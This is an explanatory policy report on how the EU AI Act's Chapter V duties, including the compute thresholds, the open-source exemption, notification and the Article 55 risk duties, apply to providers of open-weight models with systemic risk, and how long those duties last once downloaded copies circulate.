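# Continuing duties under the EU AI Act for open-weight models with systemic risk

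## The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and what changes when weights are public

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it covers AI systems, which are finished products such as CV-sorting software. The Act divides these systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large models (mostly language models) on which companies build such products. Developers of general-purpose models that reach the EU market have a basic set of duties. The Act classes the most capable of these models as models with systemic risk, and their developers have further duties.

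Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. The Act exempts their developers from some documentation duties if the licence and published information are open enough for the model to count as free and open-source. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so their developers owe the full set of duties even when they publish the weights. Several of these duties continue after release, when other people hold copies that the developer can neither see nor change. Whether the developer can still perform a duty depends on what that duty requires and how much control the developer gave up by publishing.

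### Weights, hosted access and downloads

The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts. A developer starts with more or less random values, has the network predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the predictions. The trained model's abilities depend on its weights and on its architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills about 200 gigabytes. Running it takes specialised chips, but it can be copied with just a disk and an internet connection.

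A developer that keeps a model's weights private sells access to the model. Customers send text to the developer's computers through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer's software checks the account, may screen the text, runs the model, may screen the answer, and stores a record. Every step except running the model happens outside the weights. Regulators rely on these outside steps. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the EU's voluntary rulebook for general-purpose models, lists filtering, continuous monitoring and phased access among the safety measures for the most capable models.

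Once somebody downloads the weights, the calculation moves to that person's machine and the developer's software stays behind.

| Control | The developer serves the model itself | Others download the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | The developer can record requests and answers, within privacy law and its contracts | The developer receives no record; whoever runs the copy may or may not keep one |
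| Filters | The developer screens traffic and can tighten the screening at any time | Whoever runs the copy decides whether to screen anything |
| Updates | The developer replaces the model for all users at once | A new version reaches only those who fetch it; old copies go on working |
| Account bans | The developer can cut off a customer | There is no account to cut off |
| Shutdown | The developer can switch the service off | The developer can delete its own upload, but not the copies |

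Some safeguards remain when weights are public, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and every copy carries that training. But anyone who holds a copy can remove the refusals by training it further on new examples (fine-tuning), at a small fraction of the original cost. Safeguards on hosted models also fail, since users disguise what they are asking for, filters miss things, and a customer that resells access may hide who is using the model. The difference is that a developer that hosts its model can change the service the day after it learns of a problem.

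In a middle case, a developer lets customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights. A footnote in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that control over the weights may be important in deciding whether the original developer or the customer counts as having modified the model.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

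The filters and logs in the table belong to an AI system, while the weights belong to a model. The Act attaches different duties to systems and models but does not distinguish between them very clearly. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. It defines a general-purpose AI model as a model that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be integrated into downstream systems. It does not define "AI model" on its own.

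That gap is common. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collected definitions from academic papers, standards and regulatory documents, and found 83 for AI systems and related terms but only 43 for AI models. For today's neural networks, it proposes a working distinction in which a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, while a system consists of the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The proposal has no legal force, but it is consistent with recital 97 of the Act, which describes models as typically forming part of AI systems. Under that distinction, an open-weight release gives each recipient a model and leaves them to build the system.

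Two cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why this matters, although neither arose under the Act. In China, a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application over obscene output. It faulted them rather than the underlying model because components of their system had elicited the material. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train its underlying model, and the service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. The remedy applied to the service, but the data may have remained embedded in the model. The Italian authority had a known service to stop, whereas a model with public weights may run in hundreds of services, or in none that anyone can find.

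The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even if free. The European Commission counts a first upload to a public hub for direct download as one way of doing this, alongside an API, a cloud service or a chatbot on a website. It also treats the developer as the provider when someone else owns the hub. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers providers established outside the EU.

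A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. The term therefore applies to systems rather than models. A downstream provider integrates a model into an AI system. Under the definition in the European Commission's copy of the Act, the model comes either from the same company or from another entity "based on contractual relations". That phrase fits a customer with a signed agreement better than a firm that downloaded the weights from a public hub and had no contact with the developer. The definition does not settle whether accepting a public licence is enough.

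### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 sets the lower tier, which covers every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must

- draw up technical documentation, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it current for the authorities to request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
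- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the first two items. Every provider must also cooperate with the Commission and national authorities. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, with a similar exception for free and open-source models.

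Article 55 adds the upper tier, for models with systemic risk. Roughly, that means risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. The four points of Article 55(1), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, come to this:

- (a) Evaluation. The provider tests the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model behave dangerously, which the provider must document.
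- (b) Risk assessment and mitigation. The provider assesses and reduces possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
- (c) Incident reporting. The provider keeps track of serious incidents, documents them, and reports relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. The AI Office is the Commission's department for supervising these providers.
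- (d) Cybersecurity. The provider protects the model and its physical infrastructure to an adequate level.

None of the four points distinguishes between a hosted model and a published one, and the definition of a general-purpose model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A provider that publishes its weights therefore starts with the same legal duties as one that keeps them private. In practice, release affects each duty differently. Under point (a), the provider can keep testing its own copy indefinitely, but not the versions that others have altered. Point (b) includes use as a source of risk, and the provider may no longer be able to see most of that use. Point (c) requires the provider to keep track of events that a hosting company might find in its own logs but a publisher will mostly hear about from others. Point (d) loses part of its purpose because anyone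 can download the weights without stealing them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, the Code's security controls apply until the model is publicly released or decommissioned.

### What binds: the Act, the Guidelines and the Code

The texts that deal with these duties differ in legal force. The Act is binding law. The Guidelines, which the European Commission issued in July 2025, give its interpretation of who owes the duties and when. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines. A provider that follows them can therefore expect the Commission to agree with it, though the Court might not.

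The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also published in July 2025, is voluntary. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which concerns models with systemic risk. The Code often sets out procedures for duties that the Act states only briefly. For example, Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines, including two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that has not signed the Code does not break the law merely by missing the two-day deadline. It does break the law if its delay was undue, and the Commission might well use the Code to judge what is reasonable.

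Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard requested by the European Commission) is available. Complying with a harmonised standard gives the provider a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities presume it has met its duties to the extent that the standard covers them. The Commission states that adherence to a code gives no such presumption. But if the AI Office and the board of member states have assessed the code as adequate, signing it makes compliance simpler to demonstrate, because the Commission will focus on whether the signatory keeps its commitments. The Commission may also count those commitments in the signatory's favour when setting a fine. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter.

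A signature therefore shows what a company has promised, but not that it has kept the promise or that a court would find the promised measures sufficient. Refusing to sign does not prove a breach either. Companies that don't sign must show by other adequate means how they comply, and the European Commission suggests that they do a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. It also warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to the model, since the AI Office will know less about how these companies work.

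### When duties and powers began

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. Under Article 113 of the Act, reproduced in its amended form in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, neither Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, nor the chapter containing the Commission's investigative powers applied until the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. A European Commission question-and-answer page explains that during that year the AI Office was to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

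Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require measures including risk mitigation and recall from the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time to comply with the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not change when the duties for general-purpose models start.

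### An invented example

The duties are easier to test on a particular model, so this report uses a hypothetical one from here on. In this example, a company trains a language model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights used to process each token) on 50 trillion tokens, the short fragments of text that such models read and write. Its training compute is therefore above 10^25 floating-point operations, the level at which the Act presumes a model to be among the most capable. On 1 February 2027, the company uploads the weights to a public hub under a permissive licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. On the same day, it starts selling access to the same model running on its own computers.

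The company, not the hub, is the provider of the example model. Because the release falls after both August dates, the company has no transitional period, and the Commission can use its powers from the day of release. If the paid interface is itself an AI system, the company is also the provider of that system, and under recital 97 the duties for the model continue alongside those for the system.

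Suppose that a software firm in Lyon downloads the weights and sells a customer-service assistant built on them. The firm is the provider of that assistant, and an insurer that uses it to answer policyholders is a deployer. A student who runs the model at home for fun is neither. The company that released the weights can log what its own paying customers do, filter it and cut them off. It does not know what the software firm, the insurer or the student is doing unless one of them gets in touch or it finds out some other way. Yet its risk assessment under Article 55(1)(b) must cover all of them, because that provision refers to the use of the model, not the use of the company's own service.

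## Which open-weight models are covered, and where the open-source exemption stops

The company in the example owes the Article 55 duties only if its model counts as a model with systemic risk. That depends on the model's capabilities, not on its licence or whether its weights are published. The Act uses training compute as a proxy for capabilities because a developer can calculate compute before anyone has tested the finished model.

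### What puts a model in the class

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain (the companies that build on a model and on each other's products). The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

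The word "specific" excludes harms that much weaker models can also cause, such as a chatbot giving somebody wrong tax advice. Finding and exploiting software flaws is a better candidate for a systemic risk, and the Act expressly refers to offensive cyber capabilities, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*.

A model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), it qualifies if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. A provider can try to rebut this presumption, and a model below the threshold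 can still qualify.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the class of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and as society adapts to stronger models. A model can therefore drop out of the class when others overtake it.

Open release is not part of either test, but it can affect the risk. Mondaq lists release and distribution strategies, and the possibility of removing safeguards, among the factors the Act recognises. So a company cannot avoid the systemic-risk class by publishing its model's weights, and the Commission may treat open weights as a reason for more concern.

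### Estimating the training compute

During training, a network processes each token in a forward pass and then works backwards to adjust its weights. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For large dense models, which use all their weights for every token, the European Commission accordingly gives the approximation

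C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

Many of the largest open-weight models are not dense. They are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. The Commission gives no formula for them. Its general method, however, is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, and the idle blocks perform no operations. The sensible value for P is therefore the number of active parameters. For the example model this gives

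6 × (100 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP,

or three times the threshold.

A provider may instead estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. The Commission's worked example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip, at 50% utilisation. On those figures, the example model needs about 17 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 10,000 chips, which a provider would have to plan in advance.

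The number of tokens at which a model reaches 10^25 FLOP depends heavily on its active parameters:

| Active parameters | Training tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| 20 billion | about 83 trillion |
| 49 billion | about 34 trillion |
| 100 billion | about 17 trillion |
| 405 billion | about 4 trillion |

The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. The example model would be above the 10^25 threshold anywhere within that margin, since its compute would lie between 2.1 and 3.9 × 10^25. But for a model with 49 billion active parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 8.8 × 10^24, and the true figure could be on either side of the threshold.

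The formula also omits some of the compute that counts. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning before release. If a developer trains on synthetic data (text that another model generated) and that data is not publicly accessible, the compute used to generate it counts too, even for samples the developer threw away. Suppose the developer of the 49-billion model uses a different model, with 100 billion active parameters, to generate 10 trillion tokens, and keeps the best tenth as part of the 30 trillion training tokens. Generating text needs only forward passes, so this adds about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies.

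Some other expenses stay out of the total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming, which measure a model without improving it;
- failed experiments that only taught the researchers something;
- training a parent model whose abilities the developer then transfers to a smaller one (distillation);
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training.

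The exclusion for distillation leaves a sizeable gap. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that it keeps private, train a much smaller model on the large one's outputs, and publish only the small one. The small model's total would include its own training and the generation of any private data, but none of the 10^26. A developer that starts from existing weights or merges several sets of them, however, has to add the compute that went into each. Operations count the same at any numerical precision, so training with 8-bit numbers does not lower the total.

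### Which open-weight models are above the line

Meta's Llama 3 405B is the clearest case of a covered model. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* puts its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and attributes the estimate to RTR, an Austrian regulator. The formula gives the same result for 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta released the model in 2024, so it falls under the transitional period for older models, which runs until August 2027.

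The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. If all of those parameters were active, training would pass the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after only 0.6 trillion tokens. If K3 uses a fraction of them for each token, as very large models usually do, its training compute depends on that fraction. To stay below the threshold on 36 trillion tokens, the largest training set among the Commission's worked examples, K3 would need fewer than about 46 billion active parameters, less than 2% of the total. K3 is therefore a likely candidate for the systemic-risk class, but its parameter count alone does not prove it.

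The same two numbers determine whether the presumption applies to Mistral Large 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Muse Glimmer. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters and work out how many are active. Outsiders can't work out the number of training tokens or the amount of private synthetic data from the weights, so they depend on what the developer discloses.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not appear to have published one as of early October 2026. Until it does, a company that builds on an open-weight model may not know whether the model's provider has the additional duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

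In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus, Article 51 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and this does not appear to have changed since. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation that it adopts itself) when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty. The expert advice available to the Commission includes a report on compute thresholds, part of a series that its in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published in October 2025.

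There are reasons to raise or lower the compute threshold. Digital Magazin argues that compute is a weak indicator of a model's abilities, since an efficient design can produce more dangerous capabilities with less training than an inefficient one just above the threshold. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities. A higher threshold would no longer cover models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones.

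The AI Act and the Commission's Guidelines differ on models that reach high-impact capabilities with relatively little compute. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk regardless of its training compute, and Article 52(1) requires its provider to notify the Commission. But under the Guidelines, a provider has to notify only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when the provider substantially modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A developer that matched the best models with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to meet the Article 55 duties but, on the Commission's reading, would not have to submit a notification.

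That is a realistic possibility for open-weight developers. According to The Wire China, Kimi K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding within a day of release. Article 51 allows this kind of evidence even if K3 turns out to be below the compute threshold, but one leaderboard for one kind of programming doesn't establish high-impact capabilities.

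### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the requirement or the provider learns that it will. Providers usually learn this beforehand, because they reserve chips and plan the main training run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate total training compute before that run begins. If the company in the example started its ten-week run in September 2026, it had to notify at about that time, months before the upload on 1 February 2027. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, because later training can take the model over it.

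In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how it arrived at that figure. The provider can also argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof.

The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities despite its compute. A provider can support this with benchmark results or, if training has not finished, with forecasts of them. The Commission also advises providers to describe the model's architecture, its data and the tools it will be able to use. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which becomes harder the further the compute is above the threshold. The company in the example might show that its model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, performs well below the best models available by 2027. It could not rely on the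 small size of its business, because the test is about the model.

The Commission does not accept the argument that a provider's safeguards remove the risk from a model with these capabilities. In its view, a model with existing or planned mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. The mitigations count towards the duties in Article 55, but they do not remove the model from the systemic-risk class.

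This rule makes sense for any model, since without it a provider could escape the duty to maintain safeguards by promising to have some. Open-weight models provide an additional reason, because anyone with a copy can remove trained refusals. If the Commission accepted those refusals as a ground for leaving the systemic-risk class, its decision would rest on a version of the model that many users may no longer run.

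The duties apply from the time the model first meets the condition, even while the provider contests the classification. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the original information turns out to have been substantially wrong or incomplete. For a published model, a successful challenge may come too late to save much work, because the provider has to prepare for release as though the challenge will fail.

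### Designation by the Commission

If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties run from when the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. In that case, the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons.

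The criteria for equivalence in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the model's reach, measured partly by registered users. Counting registered users works better for hosted services than for downloads, and would understate the reach of a popular open-weight model. The company in the example can count its paying customers in the EU, but the software firm in Lyon and its policyholders' insurer never registered with it.

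Open weights make it easier for the Commission to assess a model's capabilities, because EU scientists can test the model without the developer's help. LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Politico story, reports that the Joint Research Centre is evaluating open-weight models from China. A Commission spokesman said that the centre runs them on its own protected infrastructure and has not negotiated special access with the developers. The work is part of a wider scientific comparison that also covers American and European models, and the account does not connect it to a designation.

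### What the exemption removes

The exemption for free and open-source models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), is narrower than it sounds. In the table, "ordinary model" means a model that has no systemic risk and does not qualify as free and open-source.

| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model without systemic risk | Free and open-source model with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
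| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative for providers from outside the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
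| Notification of the Commission, Article 52 | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, Article 55 | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and usage. The usage information must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. If the licence withholds any of these rights, the model is open-weight but not free and open-source under the Act.

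Some licences that developers call open fail this test. The European Commission rules out licences that

- limit use to research or non-commercial purposes;
- forbid redistribution of the model or its components;
- require a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- require separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Some limits are acceptable. A licence can require credit to the authors, or require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same or comparable terms. It can also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. A provider can also verify users before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

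The model must also be free of charge, which the Commission interprets narrowly. A provider loses the exemption if it charges businesses while letting universities use the model for free, or if users must buy support to get access. It also loses the exemption if it offers the model only on its own platform and shows advertisements there. Collecting personal data as a condition of access has the same effect, unless the provider needs the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially from it. Providers can charge for optional extras without losing the exemption.

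The company in the example would meet the exemption's licence conditions, because its licence is permissive, the weights are free, and nobody has to buy its paid hosting. If its model had used less training compute and had no high-impact capabilities, the company would be exempt from the two documentation duties. Because the model has systemic risk, the open licence does not reduce the company's duties under Articles 53 and 54. Providers of models without systemic risk have a legal reason to keep their licences open, since they would lose the exemption if they added a heavy restriction. That reason disappears once a model has systemic risk, because the provider can then restrict the licence however it likes without taking on extra duties under those articles.

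### The representative in the EU

If the company in the example is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative established in the EU before it uploads the weights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the rules. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation and met its duties under Articles 53 and 55. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market, until 1 February 2037 in the example. It also answers reasoned requests from the AI Office and cooperates with the authorities when they act against the model, including when it is part of someone else's system.

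The authorities can address the representative instead of the provider. A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaking the rules must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. So when a Chinese or American developer's open-weight model enters the systemic-risk tier, someone within the EU's jurisdiction holds the developer's records and must report suspected violations. The representative has no more control over downloaded copies than the provider has.

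### The argument for stopping at systemic risk

The case for the boundary is easier to judge with its steps laid out separately.

1. The duties that the exemption removes are mainly about information. They tell the authorities and other companies what a model is and what it can do.
2. Publishing the weights, the architecture and instructions for use supplies a good deal of that information. Recital 102 treats such models as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness", and adds that they can help research, innovation and growth.
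3. Systemic risk comes from what a model can do and how far it spreads. Publication leaves the capabilities intact, widens access to them and lets users remove safeguards.
4. The duties in Article 55 exist to find and reduce that risk.
5. Openness is therefore a reason to waive some duties of information, but no reason to waive duties about risk.

This explains well why Article 55 has no exemption for open models, but less well why the documentation duties return, since public weights are just as transparent above 10^25 FLOP as below it. Those duties return because weights reveal only part of what the documentation contains. They do not show how the developer trained and tested the model, or what its evaluations found. The European Commission reasons similarly about copyright, where it denies any exemption because an open release need not reveal much about the training data. Lawmakers accepted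 a gap in the documentation for ordinary open models, but not for the most capable ones, which the AI Office has to supervise closely.

Advocates of open release dispute the third step most. They point out that public weights let independent researchers examine a model, find its flaws and develop defences without a company's permission. The Joint Research Centre's tests of Chinese models are an example. This benefit is real, and a provider could use such findings in its own risk assessment. But outside scrutiny does not repair copies that people have already downloaded, and it does not guarantee that a model is evaluated, because no researcher has a duty to evaluate it.

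Advocates also argue that regulators should measure how much risk a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, hosted models and older open models. If similar weights are already in circulation, one more set may change little. This is a strong objection to a fixed compute threshold, since the presumption will cover more and more models that are well behind the frontier. Providers can contest the presumption by showing that their model no longer matches the most advanced ones, which partly answers the objection. The objection is much weaker for an open-weight model near the frontier, because the existing alternative is a hosted model with filters and account bans, and publishing the weights offers similar abilities without those safeguards. The text of the Act does not settle the dispute, because it relies on what users could do with public weights and does not measure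 how much misuse has followed from past releases.

The compute threshold removes most of the concern that large companies can pay for compliance while university groups and small firms might give up on publishing models. Training the example model costs about 34 million dollars in computing alone, assuming two dollars per chip-hour, and an organisation with that budget can afford documentation and a representative. Most people who fine-tune such a model don't become providers, because the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

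The worry about competition is harder to dismiss for Europe as a whole. LB.ua reports that a leading German technology company is leaving the French developer Mistral for Chinese open-source models, and that without a viable European frontier model, organisations may have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. The Act applies to Chinese providers on the EU market just as it does to Mistral, so it would favour them only if the Commission enforced it less firmly against providers outside Europe.

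Applying Article 55 to publishers of weights restricts open release for some models but does not ban it for the whole class. The most serious objection is that it does amount to a ban, because the article assumes a kind of control that these publishers do not have. The European Commission, however, asks for measures that are effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk, and a publisher can test thoroughly before the upload and keep testing its own copy afterwards. That may be enough for many models. But if an evaluation finds a danger that no safeguard would contain once strangers hold the weights, the only adequate measure is to keep them private. Anyone who defends the exemption's boundary has to accept that Article 55 restricts open release in such cases.

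## How long the duties last when copies stay in circulation

The duties for the example model start months before its release, but neither Article 53 nor Article 55 sets an end date. Recital 114 comes closest to setting one, since it calls for providers to take "appropriate measures along the entire model's lifecycle". The Act does not define "lifecycle". In its Guidelines, the European Commission treats the lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run and covering the model's "development, market availability, and use", but does not say what ends it.

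*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets a shorter period for one task, post-market monitoring, which lasts "until the retirement of the model from being made available on the market". The shorter period hardly matters for a hosted model, because supply and use end on the same day when the provider switches off its service. The provider of an open-weight model may stop supplying it years before other suppliers do, and people may keep using it long after that.

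Signatories of the Code commit to assessing risk along the whole lifecycle, using light evaluations, post-market monitoring and information about serious incidents. Of these, only the post-market monitoring ends when a model is retired. Signatories must still consider the same monitoring methods when they keep track of incidents, because that commitment also covers the whole lifecycle.

### The provider's own later versions

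Suppose that in June 2027 the company fine-tunes the example model to write better code and uploads the result as version 1.1. The European Commission would still treat this as the same model. Any development after the large pre-training run, by the provider or on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Developers compress weights, merge them and train one version on another's outputs, so it is hard to say where one model stops and the next begins. The Commission therefore counts the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, which a developer can date.

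Under the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide, a general handbook on EU product rules, a product with important changes to its performance, purpose or type "may be considered as a new product". The Commission applies this idea to outsiders who heavily modify a model, but not to the original provider. The distinction makes sense because a provider can plan for its own changes but can't foresee other people's.

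If version 1.1 counts as the same model, the company doesn't have to submit a second notification, but it may still have to reassess the risks. Under the Code, if a deliberate change undermines the case for accepting the model's risks, the signatory must complete a full risk assessment and update its Model Report (its report to the AI Office on why the risks are acceptable) before it supplies the changed version.

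The rule can also bring an already published model into the systemic-risk class. Take the model with 49 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If its developer publishes it and later trains it on another 5 trillion tokens, the formula adds

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

and the total comes to about 1.03 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The developer could object that recital 111 refers to computation that improves a model "prior to deployment". But the Commission expects providers to track compute throughout the lifecycle, so it would probably count the extra training.

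The older version, which many people would already have downloaded, would then be part of a model with systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues define "model" to include the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their variants with few or no safeguards, and any widely used versions. A popular first version therefore remains part of a signatory's risk assessment after a better one replaces it.

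### After the hub page is gone

On 1 March 2029, the company deletes the example model's hub page and closes its paid service. A hosting business still offers the files for download, volunteers share them on a file-sharing network, and the software firm in Lyon still runs its assistant. If the company had kept its paid service open, it would still be supplying the model, and its duties would plainly continue. With the service closed, there are three ways to read the texts on how long those duties last.

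**The duties end with the provider's own supply.** The Act puts the duties on the company that placed the model on the market, and that company can withdraw only what it supplies. The Blue Guide gives this reading some support because it applies "placing on the market" to each individual product rather than to a type of product. A copy that a hosting business makes in 2030 is arguably a product the company never supplied.

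Under the Code, the Act's definition prevails for any term that Article 3 of the Act defines. The definition of "making available on the market", in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of Article 3, doesn't limit commercial supply to the provider. So if the business hosting the model is commercial, the model is still available on the market and has not been retired.

**The duties continue while anyone supplies the model commercially.** This follows from the same definition and from the Guidelines' reference to "market availability". Under the Blue Guide, product rules also cover later acts of supply until a product reaches its end user. The company could have expected the mirrors, since it invited redistribution in its licence.

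The Act defines importers and distributors only for AI systems, so a business that mirrors a model has neither role. This gap could be read to mean that the provider must stay responsible, because nobody else is, or that lawmakers never designed rules for redistributing models. The provider might also never learn when its duties end. A volunteer network that shares the files probably isn't a commercial activity, so the end date would depend on when the last business stopped offering them.

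**The duties continue while people use the model.** The Guidelines treat use as part of the lifecycle and don't limit it to use of the provider's own service. Article 55(1)(b) lists use as a source of risk, and the Code defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors". The purpose of the duties also supports this, since a copy can cause harm whether or not anyone still offers downloads. The Blue Guide offers less support, because its rules on supply mostly stop applying once a product reaches the end user.

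| Duty | Ends with own supply | Ends with last commercial supply | Ends with last use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, Article 55(1)(a) and (b) | Stops on 1 March 2029 | Continues while a business offers the files | Continues while anyone runs a copy |
| Incident tracking and reporting, Article 55(1)(c) | Stops on 1 March 2029 | Continues while a business offers the files | Continues while anyone runs a copy |
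| Updating documentation, Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | Stops on 1 March 2029 | Continues while a business offers the files | Continues while anyone runs a copy |
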